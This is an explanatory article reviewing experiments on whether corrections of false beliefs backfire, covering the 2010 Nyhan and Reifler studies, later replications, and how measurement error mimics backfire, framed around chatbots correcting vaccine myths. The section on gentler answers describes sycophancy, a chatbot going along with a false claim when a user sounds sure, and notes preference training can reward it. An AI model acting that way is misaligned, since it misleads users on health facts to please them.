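# The backfire effect and how AI systems should correct false beliefs

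## What a correction is and what counts as backfire

A correction is a message saying that a claim is false, usually with evidence or an alternative explanation. The backfire effect is the reported tendency of a correction to strengthen the false belief it contradicts. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous with experiments published in 2010, and for some years researchers and fact-checkers worried that corrections might do more harm than good. Most later experiments did not find the effect, and Nyhan himself came to think it extremely rare in practice. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) attributes the persistence of false beliefs to other causes, such as corrections whose effects fade and corrections that never reach the people who need them.

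The worry matters again now that people bring their beliefs to AI chatbots. Suppose a user tells one that they are skipping the flu shot this year because it gives people the flu. This is a misbelief, a belief that the best available evidence contradicts. Flu shots contain killed virus or a single protein from the virus, neither of which can cause flu, according to the CDC page *Misconceptions about Seasonal Flu and Flu Vaccines*. In a survey of more than 1,600 US adults, 46% did not know that the shot cannot give people flu, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Annenberg study reveals the American public is misinformed about the flu* (2023).

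The chatbot could answer "no, it can't" and give the reason. If that plain "no" would make the user believe the myth more firmly, there is a case for a gentler answer, or perhaps for one that agrees a little first.

Some people who use chatbots for health information hold false beliefs about vaccines. In *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,480 US adults by the health policy organization KFF, 35% of those who used AI chatbots for health information at least weekly thought it definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never used chatbots that way. This is only a correlation. Chatbots may be spreading the myth, or people who already doubt their doctors may be turning to chatbots.

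### Four outcomes

A user might rate the flu claim at 7 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). After the correction, the rating might drop to where it would be if the user had never heard the claim, say 1. It might also drop only to 4, stay at 7, or rise to 8. Only the rise is backfire, though people tend to call the other disappointing results backfire too. A correction that moves someone from 7 to 4 has substantially weakened the false belief, and one that leaves them at 7 has failed to help but hasn't made anything worse.

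The partial drop is the usual result. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for people's continued reliance on a false claim in their reasoning after a correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard task, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced in 1988 and Johnson and Seifert took up in 1994. Participants read ten to fifteen short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable materials started the fire, and a later one withdraws this. Participants then answer open questions about the event. Many still reason as though the flammable materials had been there, including people who demonstrably remember the correction.

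Researchers often run this task with two comparison groups, one that reads the false cause without a correction and one that never reads it. The corrected group's reliance on the false cause typically falls between theirs. Backfire would mean that the corrected group relied on it more than the group that read it without a correction.

A drop in belief can also wear off, which *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) calls belief regression. If the user's belief rating falls from 7 to 4 today and is back at 6 next month, the correction has mostly failed, but it hasn't backfired, because the rating is still below 7.

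### Backfire as a comparison

The word "rise" hides a question: a rise compared with what? The useful definition compares two averages:

average belief with the correction − average belief without it > 0

"Without it" means what the same people would have believed at the same moment if nobody had corrected them. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they approximate it by randomly assigning some people to read the correction and others to a no-correction control group. Because only chance separates the two groups, the control group's average belief is a fair estimate of what the corrected group would have believed otherwise.

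Swire-Thompson and colleagues also accept what people believed before the correction as a second baseline, and other definitions in the field do the same. The two baselines can give different results. Suppose average belief in the flu claim rises from 6.0 in September to 6.4 in October among people who read a correction in between. Compared with their earlier belief, this looks like backfire. But if a control group rose from 6.0 to 6.9 over the same weeks, perhaps because a rumor was going around, the correction kept belief half a point lower than it would otherwise have been. Ratings also vary when nothing has happened, since people rarely use a scale in exactly the same way twice. A before-and-after comparison with no control group treats all of these changes as effects of the correction.

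Chance can put more firm believers in one group than in the other, especially when the groups are small. Researchers who compare the groups only once, after the correction, have no earlier rating that would reveal this. But the design usually needs just one session, and it avoids a first round of questions that would repeat the false claim.

The strongest design combines the two. Everyone gives a rating before and after, only some people get the correction in between, and the researchers compare how the two groups' ratings changed. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected one group straight away, and asked everyone again three weeks later. In the second of their two experiments, they randomly assigned 268 people to the correction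 group and 264 to the control group. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* uses a similar design for vaccine myths, with questions before the correction, right after it and a week later.

Even this design yields averages, and an average can hide people who moved the other way. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set out the problem formally. Applied to a correction, it goes like this. Each person *i* has two potential answers: *Y*ᵢ(correction), the belief they would report after reading the correction, and *Y*ᵢ(control), the belief they would report without it. The effect on that person is the difference,

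τᵢ = *Y*ᵢ(correction) − *Y*ᵢ(control)

and the person backfires if τᵢ is above zero. But each person either reads the correction or doesn't, so one of the two answers is always missing and no one can ever observe τᵢ. What an experiment can estimate is its average.

Suppose a correction lowers belief by 3 points in eight users out of ten and raises it by 2 points in the other two. The average effect is a drop of 2 points, so the correction appears to work even though it backfired for two users. An average rise in belief means the correction backfired for at least some people, but an average drop can occur whether it lowered belief in everyone or only in most people.

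One partial remedy is to calculate the average separately for people a theory predicts will resist, such as those who start out opposed to the evidence. Another is to check the spread of answers, since a correction that raises some people's ratings and lowers others' should widen it. Guess and Coppock checked this in a survey of 2,122 Americans, some of whom saw evidence for or against gun control, and found about the same spread in every group. This is mildly reassuring, but they consider the test only partly informative because a wider spread can have other causes.

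A single conversation can't establish that a correction backfired. When a chatbot corrects a user's false belief about a vaccine and the user responds with three more reasons to distrust it, this looks like backfire, but the user may be arguing harder without believing the claim more strongly. We also can't observe what that user would have believed without the correction. Cook and BaerbelW (2020), in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, acknowledge that communicators may see apparent backfire in everyday life, but say it is unusual in experiments.

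### Beliefs, attitudes and intentions

So far we have discussed changes in factual beliefs, which are views about what is true that evidence can show to be wrong. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable judgment, such as thinking that vaccines are bad overall. An intention is a plan to act, such as a plan to skip the shot. Beliefs, attitudes and intentions often don't change together.

The clearest example involves the myth that a flu shot can cause flu. *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment with 1,000 US adults. Nyhan and Reifler first asked participants how worried they were about serious side effects from vaccines, and about a quarter were very or extremely concerned. They then randomly assigned participants to read a correction, information about the dangers of flu, or nothing. The correction, taken almost word for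 word from the CDC, began with the statement that a flu shot cannot cause flu and explained that the virus in the shot is dead. It also described trials comparing the vaccine with salt-water shots. The vaccinated people had sorer, redder arms, but no more fever, aches or coughing.

Belief in the myth fell. Among less worried people, 39% called it somewhat or very accurate without the correction, compared with 27% with it. Among the very worried, the figures were 70% and 51%, though this drop was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. So even the people we would most expect to resist the correction seem to have moved toward the facts.

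Among very worried respondents, 46% of those who did not see the correction said they were likely to get vaccinated, compared with 27% of those who did. Less worried respondents showed no significant change. Nyhan and Reifler infer that the very worried respondents, having lost one reason for avoiding the vaccine, thought of others.

That result isn't backfire by the definition above, because belief in the false claim went down. Swire-Thompson and colleagues still list it among reported backfire effects, since some studies in this field measure belief, while others measure intended behavior or the use of a false claim in answering questions. Anyone who reads that a correction "backfired" has to check which of these rose or fell.

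The evidence for the drop in intention is also weaker than it looks. Only 226 participants across all three conditions were very worried, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect barely excludes zero. Nyhan and Reifler had no record of who got vaccinated. They surveyed participants again after about a month, but too many of the most worried had dropped out by then to tell whether the effect lasted. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report that Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 with the same methods and items and found no backfire of any kind.

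Still, the distinction holds however one interprets that result. A user may accept that the shot can't cause flu and skip it anyway. Nyhan describes a similar pattern in politics, where people often accept a corrected fact but assign blame for it in a way that suits their side, so their opinion of the issue doesn't change. A developer who checked only whether users planned to get vaccinated could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had failed to correct them.

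### Two proposed mechanisms

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why a correction might strengthen the false belief itself. One is worldview backfire, which they attribute to people defending a political or personal identity. In this account, a correction that threatens the identity prompts people to think of counterarguments, and these leave them more convinced than they were before.

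Familiarity backfire is backfire attributed to repeating the false claim in the correction. Telling people that the flu shot does not cause flu means mentioning the two together, which can make the false claim feel more familiar, and people are more inclined to believe claims that feel familiar.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If corrections backfire because they threaten people's identity, the chatbot should avoid sounding like an opponent. If they backfire because repeating a myth makes it more familiar, tone hardly matters, and the chatbot should avoid restating the myth.

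### Gentler answers and agreeing answers

The case for a gentle chatbot rests mostly on the worldview explanation, but "gentle" covers several different things a chatbot can do.

Softening is any change to the tone, order or wording of a correction that is meant to make it easier to accept. For example, the chatbot might first say that many people do get a sore arm from the shot, then say that the shot cannot cause flu. That answer is softer than a bare "no", but it still contains an explicit refutation, which is a direct statement that the claim is false.

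Hedging is wording that expresses more doubt or qualification than a plain statement would. "Most experts don't think the vaccine usually causes flu" is hedged and misleading, because it suggests the vaccine might sometimes cause flu. A correction can include extra detail without hedging. The CDC text in the 2012 experiment mentioned that the nasal spray can cause a runny nose or a headache, which is true and doesn't weaken the refutation.

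Validation means telling users that they are right about something, which can be a feeling, a piece of reasoning, or the claim itself. A chatbot validates a feeling when it says it's understandable to be wary of a shot that once left you feeling ill. It validates reasoning when it says it's reasonable to suspect a shot if you fell ill the next day, even if the shot wasn't the cause. It validates the claim when it agrees that the vaccine can give people flu. An answer can validate the feeling or the reasoning and still refute the myth, but if it validates the claim, it no longer corrects the user.

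Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it. For example, a system is sycophantic if it corrects the flu myth when a user asks neutrally but goes along with it when a user sounds sure. The term describes a pattern across many answers, so a single kind sentence to a nervous user doesn't count. Preference training, which tunes a model toward the answers people prefer, can reward this pattern.

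The claim under test is that gentler or agreeing answers correct people better than plain ones. It has some initial support from *Confronting core issues*, a study that used the language model GPT-3 to write personalized arguments against people's most deeply held positions. Attitudes hardened, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. A plain "no, and here is why" is not vitriolic, however, and the finding concerned attitudes, whereas the flu myth is a factual belief.

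Showing that plain corrections backfire would not show that gentler ones work better, though people often argue for gentleness on that basis. The gentler corrections might backfire too, or might leave the user's belief at 7. Even if plain corrections never backfire, a gentler one could still lower the belief to 3 where the plain one lowers it only to 4. Finding out whether gentleness helps requires randomly assigning users to a plain correction, a gentler one or none, and then measuring what they believe about the vaccine, not how much they liked the answer.

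## Arguing back: the 2010 experiments and the attempts to repeat them

The case for worldview backfire rests largely on a few experiments with American undergraduates. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some copies of each article also contained a correction. In two of the experiments, conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more than conservatives who didn't.

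### How arguing could strengthen a belief

Psychologists had already found many times that people look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, and the proposed mechanism starts from this finding. Suppose someone who supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq believes that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, then reads that the CIA has concluded he had no stockpiles. They dislike the news, so they argue with it in their head. Perhaps they recall that he had used chemical weapons before, or reason that he had months to move them across a border. Each rebuttal is also a reason to hold the original belief. If they then answer a survey question about the weapons, they draw on the reasons they have in mind, which now include more support for their belief than before they read the news.

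Nyhan and Reifler took this account from earlier work in political psychology. They quote Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, who wrote that people who argue hard enough may end up with "more attitudinally congruent information in mind than before the debate".

Arguing back produces backfire only if the new arguments outweigh the correction. Suppose a reader starts with two reasons for the belief and one against, and the correction adds another against. If they think of one rebuttal, they have three reasons for and two against, which is weaker support than the two to one they began with. If they think of four, they have six for and two against, and the belief should get stronger. A reader whose rebuttals don't outweigh the correction will still move toward the facts, but less than they would have without arguing back.

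Based on this theory, Nyhan and Reifler expected the backfire effect only among people whose politics made the false claim attractive, and thought it more likely on issues those people cared about. They also accepted that enough clear evidence would eventually change even these people's minds.

### The regression

To test the theory, Nyhan and Reifler had to find out whether a correction's effect depended on the reader's politics. They used this regression:

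*Y* = β₀ + β₁ · Correction + β₂ · Ideology + β₃ · (Correction × Ideology) + β₄ · Knowledge

*Y* is agreement with the false claim, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Correction is 1 for students whose article included the correction and 0 for the rest. Ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative), and Knowledge is a score on five factual questions about politics. The β₃ term is an interaction, which lets the correction have a different effect on students with different politics. Collecting the terms that involve the correction gives its effect on a student of any given ideology:

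effect of the correction = β₁ + β₃ × Ideology

A negative effect means the correction lowered belief in the false claim, and a positive effect means it backfired. For a claim that appeals to conservatives, the theory predicts a positive β₃, so the effect rises toward the right of the scale and may become positive there. For a claim that appeals to liberals, it predicts a negative β₃. A significant β₃ isn't evidence of backfire by itself, because a correction could lower everyone's belief but lower it less on one side.

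### Five experiments, two backfires

The students all attended a Catholic university in the Midwest and took part for course credit. In fall 2005, 130 of them read an article, attributed to the Associated Press, about a campaign speech in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added that a CIA report had found no stockpiles or active weapons program at the time of the invasion.

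Nyhan and Reifler found that, among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who did not see the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who did. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. In the regression, β₁ was 0.240 and β₃ was 0.359, so the correction's predicted effect on the five-point agreement scale was a drop of about 0.84 points for a very liberal student (0.240 − 3 × 0.359) and a rise of about 1.32 points for a very conservative one (0.240 + 3 × 0.359).

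Nyhan and Reifler ran further experiments in spring 2006, with 197 students. One used Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, which most economists who had studied the question rejected. The correction reported that revenue had fallen for three years after the first cut and had recovered only slightly. Among the 60 conservatives, 36% of those who did not see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. Agreement among the other students differed little, at 31% without the correction and 28% with it.

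They also repeated the Iraq experiment with a shorter correction and a simpler question, and this time the correction worked on conservatives. To see whether a correction would backfire among liberals, they tested a claim the Democratic candidates had made in the 2004 campaign, that Bush had banned stem-cell research. He had restricted federal funding, but private research was still legal. The correction lowered belief among centrists and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals.

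A fifth experiment, reported only in a footnote, tested a correction of the filmmaker Michael Moore's claim that the US had gone to war in Afghanistan to get a gas pipeline built. It found no significant effects.

The paper's coefficients give the following effects for students in the middle and at the two ends of the scale:

| Claim corrected | Very liberal | Centrist | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
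| Iraqi weapons, 2005 | −0.84 | +0.24 | +1.32 |
| Tax cuts raised revenue, 2006 | −0.45 | +0.15 | +0.74 |
| Iraqi weapons, 2006 | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.93 |
| Stem-cell ban, 2006 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.89 |

The +0.62 in the third row is the odd figure. Taken literally, it means that very liberal students became more convinced that Iraq had the weapons when they read that it didn't, which no theory of identity predicts. Nyhan and Reifler noticed a similar result in a more detailed version of the model, but when they compared left-of-center students directly, they found no significant difference between those who had read the correction and those who hadn't.

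The likely reason is that the effect in the equation has to change by the same amount with each step along the ideology scale. If a correction works well on conservatives and does little for anyone else, the best-fitting straight line can rise above zero at the liberal end. The estimates for very conservative students in the two backfire experiments depend on the same assumption. The raw percentages matter here because they don't depend on it.

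Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the Iraq result may have reversed because the students had less motive to argue. By 2006 the Bush administration was relying less on weapons as its reason for the war, and polls showed fewer conservatives naming Iraq as the country's most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler looked separately at the 34 students who did name Iraq and found that the correction failed among the conservatives in that group. They acknowledge that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit". Only eight of the 34 were right of center, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

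They also considered whether conservatives had simply distrusted the press. In 2006 they randomly labeled the articles as coming from the New York Times or FoxNews.com, and the label made no significant difference. They argue that people who distrust a source should ignore it, which would leave their belief unchanged rather than strengthen it. That seems right, but the experiments recorded only how much students agreed with the claims, not what arguments they thought of, so the counterarguing remained an inference.

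### How much 33 students can show

The jump from 32% to 64% is the most striking figure in the paper, and it comes from very few people. Nyhan and Reifler don't report how many of the 33 conservatives were in each group, but the percentages narrow it down. Only two splits of 33 people round to those figures:

- 6 of 19 without the correction and 9 of 14 with it
- 7 of 22 without the correction and 7 of 11 with it

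For either split, the standard formula for a difference between two proportions gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 65 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from practically no backfire effect to a huge one. If four or five of the students who read the correction had answered differently, the two groups would have agreed with the claim at about the same rate.

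This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages. Nyhan and Reifler tested the interaction with a regression that used the full five-point scale and all 130 students, and found it significant at the 1% level. That is better evidence than the percentages alone, though it assumes that the correction's effect changes linearly with ideology. The tax-cut result is somewhat firmer. If its 60 conservatives were split roughly evenly between conditions, the same calculation gives an interval from about 5 to about 55 points.

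The wording of the 2005 question may also have mattered. Nyhan and Reifler asked students whether Iraq had had an active program and large stockpiles, "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived. In the correction, students read that he had decided to destroy his known chemical stockpiles in the 1990s. A student who remembered reading that he destroyed his weapons could agree with part of the question, especially if already inclined to. In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler cut the reference to hiding or destroying weapons from the question and the reference to destruction from the correction, and the backfire disappeared. They mention the simpler question as one possible reason, since it left less room for argument.

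Two positive results out of five, both in small subgroups, could also be partly due to chance. The obvious next step was to repeat the experiments with more people and more claims.

### Wood and Porter go looking for backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter were graduate students when the 2010 paper came out. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected to find backfire across the political spectrum and had planned to identify which issues caused it in liberals and which in conservatives. They ran their studies during the 2016 presidential primaries, using some of the most controversial politicians and statements they could find, and still had trouble producing backfire.

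An early version of *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016), posted in August 2016, covered 8,100 people and 36 issues. Only one issue produced backfire, and it was again Iraqi weapons. Wood and Porter told Poynter that the effect appeared with a convoluted survey question and went away with a simpler one. The final version, published in a journal in 2019, covers more than 10,100 people, five experiments and 52 issues. Its abstract reports no correction that triggered backfire and leaves out the Iraq exception. That exception suggests that the 2005 result may have been more than a chance finding among 33 students. Something about the question could produce the pattern again, but if a change of wording removes the pattern, it is hard to read as a general fact about how conservatives respond to corrections.

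Wood and Porter were looking for what they call factual backfire, a stronger belief in the false claim itself. They didn't count it as backfire when one side moved less than the other, which happened often, or when people accepted a fact but kept the same view on policy. Porter said they had no evidence that the corrections changed policy views at all. These exclusions fit the theory they were testing, but they make "no backfire" a narrower finding than "corrections persuade people".

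According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant response on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Conservatives, the only group to backfire in 2010, responded on about as many issues as liberals did.

Some critics objected that Wood and Porter often corrected what a politician had implied rather than said. Hillary Clinton, for example, spoke of an "epidemic of gun violence" without saying that it was rising, and the correction pointed out that gun violence had fallen by about half in twenty years. Such an indirect correction may provoke less arguing because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Wood replied that he and Porter had tested literal corrections separately and found no difference in how people responded.

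Their explanation for the lack of backfire, as Flynn and Li put it in a summary also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, is that most people tend to avoid the mental effort of arguing against corrections. In terms of the tally above, a typical survey participant thinks of one rebuttal or none, and almost never four.

### Strong opinions and hostile evidence

If people backfire because they are defending an identity, then backfire should be even easier to find in opinions about guns or the death penalty than in beliefs about facts. Guess and Coppock tested this in three experiments by showing people evidence or arguments on a contested issue and checking whether those who started out opposed became more opposed. They call this backlash, a term that covers attitudes as well as beliefs.

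Their gun-control survey began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, during a heated national debate about gun laws. The evidence hardly changed opinions on specific policies. On whether gun laws should be stricter in general, the only clear effect was that supporters of stricter laws became less supportive after seeing evidence that such laws don't work.

In the minimum-wage experiment, 1,169 people watched two persuasive videos or two neutral ones. (The published article gives 1,170, which a later note, *Errata*, corrects using the article's own data.) People who already favored a higher minimum wage and watched two videos against it named an amount about $1.70 lower than similar people who saw one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favor named an amount about 60 cents higher, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

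The death-penalty experiment, with 686 people, was based on the study that started much of this research. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed capital punishment the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both groups reported that their views had become more extreme. Those students all saw one study on each side, so Guess and Coppock added groups that saw two studies pointing the same way, or inconclusive studies. Supporters and opponents responded almost identically on the factual question. Seeing two studies in favor of deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven in both groups. Opinions of the death penalty itself moved less, especially among opponents.

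Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. In the one exception, supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it scored only 0.04 higher on an index of policy views, with a standard error of 0.06, so the true effect could easily be zero or slightly negative.

These experiments don't rule out that corrections sometimes backfire for some people. Guess and Coppock also note that their participants read fairly dry material alone. They suspect that people might respond differently where the two sides routinely insult each other, but leave that to future research.

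### The two teams work together

Nyhan and Reifler welcomed the challenge. Nyhan accepted Wood and Porter's paper for a conference panel he was chairing and gave them notes on it, and the four then designed a study together. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019), they chose the 2016 presidential campaign as the setting because partisans ought to have every reason to argue there.

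Donald Trump's speech at the Republican convention had described a country overrun by rising crime. On September 30, 2016, the researchers showed people one of five articles. One was about birdwatching, and one reported Trump's claims without comment. A third added a fact-check citing federal statistics on the long-term fall in violent crime. The other two followed the fact-check with a rebuttal from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. In one of these, he also suggested that the FBI couldn't be trusted. In effect, these two articles gave readers counterarguments that they would otherwise have had to think of themselves.

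The study used two samples, 1,203 people from the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 from the online work site Mechanical Turk. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters' average belief that crime had risen was 4.17 out of 5 whether they read about birds or about Trump's claims. The average was 3.31 with the fact-check, 3.62 with the rebuttal added, and 3.65 with the attack on the FBI added as well. So the counterarguments may have weakened the correction somewhat, but they did not come close to reversing it.

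Nyhan and colleagues found that when the article included the fact-check, Trump supporters rated it as less fair and federal crime statistics as less accurate. They found fault with the unwelcome evidence, much as the theory predicts, but their belief about crime still moved toward that evidence.

A second experiment ran on the night of the first presidential debate, while the claim was still fresh. Participants who had signed up to watch the debate saw Trump's statement that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half also read that unemployment in both states had fallen. The fact-check weakened the belief that unemployment had risen, by 0.54 points on a 5-point scale among Trump supporters and 0.34 among Clinton supporters. The fact-checks did not change how favorably people saw Trump in either experiment, which fits Wood and Porter's finding that people can accept a fact without changing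 their politics.

Other researchers had already found much the same with Trump's statements. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) describes two experiments in which people who were told why his false claims were false still believed them less than they had at the start. Nyhan and Reifler have since worked with Lavigne, Fogarty and others on a study of one of the most partisan claims in recent American politics, that fraud was widespread in the 2020 election. They found that even Trump supporters changed their views about fraud claims when randomly assigned to see fact-checks.

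### Outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence is American, and American politics is unusually polarized. In September and October 2020, Porter and Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, working with fact-checking organizations in each country, and they published the results in 2021. George Washington University's *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs* reports that they randomly assigned participants to see fact-checks or not, then asked them questions about the claims. The experiments used 22 fact-checks in all. Two of the false claims, that salt water kills Covid-19 and that the planet is cooling, appeared in all four countries, according to *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*, from the university's institute for data and democracy (IDDP).

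The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by similar amounts in all four countries. Wood told the engineering institution IET, in *fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study*, that the team found no evidence of backfire. A study of Chinese university students, *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, found none either, although the fact-checks failed to persuade some students.

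Many of these claims, such as the one about salt water, probably mattered less to people's identities than the Iraq war did to American conservatives in 2005. The four-country study is therefore good evidence that fact-checks work in very different societies, but weaker evidence about how people there would react to a correction of a belief they care deeply about.

### Where backfire might still happen

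The best-known recent experiment on the other side of this debate took place on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) surveyed American Democrats and Republicans who used the site regularly. They then offered randomly selected participants money to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations with opposing political views. Republicans who followed the liberal account ended up substantially more conservative than Republicans who hadn't received the offer. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but not by a statistically significant amount.

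This was a randomized experiment in a natural setting, and it found that people's views moved away from the messages they saw, so it deserves to be taken seriously. But it measured political attitudes, using questions about government and policy. It didn't correct a false claim or measure belief in one. A month of messages from political opponents also contains more than evidence, including insults, slogans and reminders of which side people are on. The result suggests that contact with the other side's politics can harden people's views, but it doesn't show whether correcting a false belief would strengthen it.

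The result of the Twitter experiment fits Guess and Coppock's suspicion about hostile settings. The tone and the messenger may provoke people more than the facts do, but the experiment could not separate their effects because people encountered all three together.

Some researchers still treat backfire as real under particular conditions. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites several cases involving climate change. In one, Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after reading about possible health effects. In another, information about the scientific consensus on global warming backfired among strong supporters of unregulated free markets. The paper also offers a theory that could explain such results. It assumes that people want to express their true views but don't want to seem extreme compared with those around them. Under that assumption, new information about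 what others think can shift the attitudes people express in unexpected directions.

The theory is about what people say, which may differ from what they believe, and the health example is about support for policies. The free-market case is closer to the backfire effect proper, but it involves one subgroup, where chance findings are a particular risk. Nyhan, by contrast, concludes from the research that consensus messages generally increase stated belief in human-caused climate change, though both could be true of different people.

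Porter has suggested that the Iraq war may have been exceptional. It stirred intense feelings for years, and a very partisan administration had staked a great deal on the claim about weapons. If so, the 2005 result could have been genuine, but we could still learn little from it about corrections in general. Wood, who was more skeptical, told Poynter that a simpler question and a less unusual group of participants might have shown no backfire even then. The disagreement probably can't be settled, because nobody can rerun the experiment on conservatives in 2005.

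### The reputation of the finding

The 2010 paper became one of the most widely cited in its field, and Nyhan (2021) traces how people came to overstate its findings. He and Reifler had concluded that corrections "may fail to reduce misperceptions and can sometimes increase them" in the group most inclined to believe the claim. But ABC News told its audience that when facts contradict our beliefs, we either ignore them or twist them to support our positions. Others took the paper to show that all corrections do harm, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. Nyhan says the findings support neither claim.

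The paper itself may have made it easier to conclude that corrections generally backfire. Its abstract refers to "several instances" of backfire, when there were two clear ones, and the null result on Michael Moore's claim is easy to miss in a footnote. But the text plainly reports that the second Iraq experiment had the opposite result, and anyone who read that far would have had trouble drawing that conclusion.

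The finding also seemed to explain why false beliefs persist after they are corrected. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, more than ten years after the government concluded that there were none. Corrections that backfired could account for this, but a false belief can also last because people keep hearing it from politicians they trust.

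## How measurement error looks like backfire

Even a correction that works on everyone will seem to backfire for some people, because people rarely give the same rating twice. Suppose 1,000 users rate the claim that flu shots cause flu from 0 to 10, read a correction, and rate it again. Even if the correction lowered every user's belief by a full point, we would expect about 320 of them to give a higher rating the second time. Those higher ratings could be mistaken for a backfire effect in about a third of users.

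### Two ratings, two errors

A rating is a person's actual belief plus some error. The error covers whatever would make them answer differently on another day, such as their mood, a careless click or hesitation between a 6 and a 7. A before-and-after comparison contains two of these errors:

measured change = true change + (error in second rating − error in first rating)

If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about two-thirds of ratings fall within 1.5 points of the person's actual belief. If the errors are also independent, their variances add rather than cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.12 points.

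Suppose the correction lowers everyone's belief by 1 point. A user's rating still rises if the two errors together add more than 1 point, which is 1 ÷ 2.12 = 0.47 standard deviations. About 32% of a bell curve lies above that, so about 32% of users would appear to believe the claim more strongly after the correction. If the error in each rating is only 0.75 points, the figure falls to about 17%. With no correction and no true change in belief, half of users' ratings would rise and half would fall.

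| | Any rise, error 1.5 | Any rise, error 0.75 | Rise of 2 or more, error 1.5 | Rise of 2 or more, error 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50% | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| Everyone's belief falls by 1 | 32% | 17% | 8% | 0.2% |

Real percentages will differ somewhat because people rate in whole numbers from 0 to 10. But a backfire rate means little until we know how many people would have raised their rating even without a correction.

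The usual measure of this kind of error is test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's answers to a question agree when they are asked it twice with nothing in between. Researchers normally report it as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the model above,

reliability = variance of true beliefs ÷ (variance of true beliefs + variance of error)

If people's actual beliefs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the noisier question has a reliability of 0.74 and the better one 0.92. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues give 0.70 as the usual recommended minimum for a single question. A question could meet that minimum and still make nearly a third of successfully corrected people appear to backfire.

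Asking several questions about the same belief reduces measurement error, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Averaging four questions with independent errors of 1.5 points halves the error to 0.75. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 37% of single-question measures in the literature showed backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Single questions accounted for 81% of the backfire effects they found. We would expect this pattern if measurement error produced many of the reported effects, although studies that ask one question may also differ from the others in other ways.

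Some of what the model treats as error may be real uncertainty. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that even people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood about climate change or vaccine side effects often answered differently when asked again. People who were certain that electrons are larger than atoms were about as inconsistent. Graham interprets these answers as guesses based on mistaken reasoning rather than firm beliefs. If so, a user whose rating goes from 5 to 7 after a correction may not have had a settled belief for the correction to strengthen.

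### People who start at the extremes

Error causes more trouble when researchers select people by their first rating. If someone rates a claim at 1, error is more likely to have pushed that rating down than up, so their next rating will tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the average rating is 5 and the question's reliability is 0.40. People who first answered 1 will, on average, answer 5 − 0.40 × 4 = 3.4 the second time, even without a correction. A correction that lowers their belief by a full point still leaves them at 2.4, an apparent rise of 1.4 points. With a reliability of 0.85, they would average 0.6 after the same correction, which would correctly appear to have lowered their belief.

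Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a likely example from a 2015 experiment by Horne and others with 315 adults. After a correction, attitudes to vaccines improved most among people who had started with the least favorable ones, while those who had started with the most favorable appeared to backfire. Horne's team attributed this backfire to regression to the mean, and it is hard to see why a defense of vaccines would threaten the people who liked them best.

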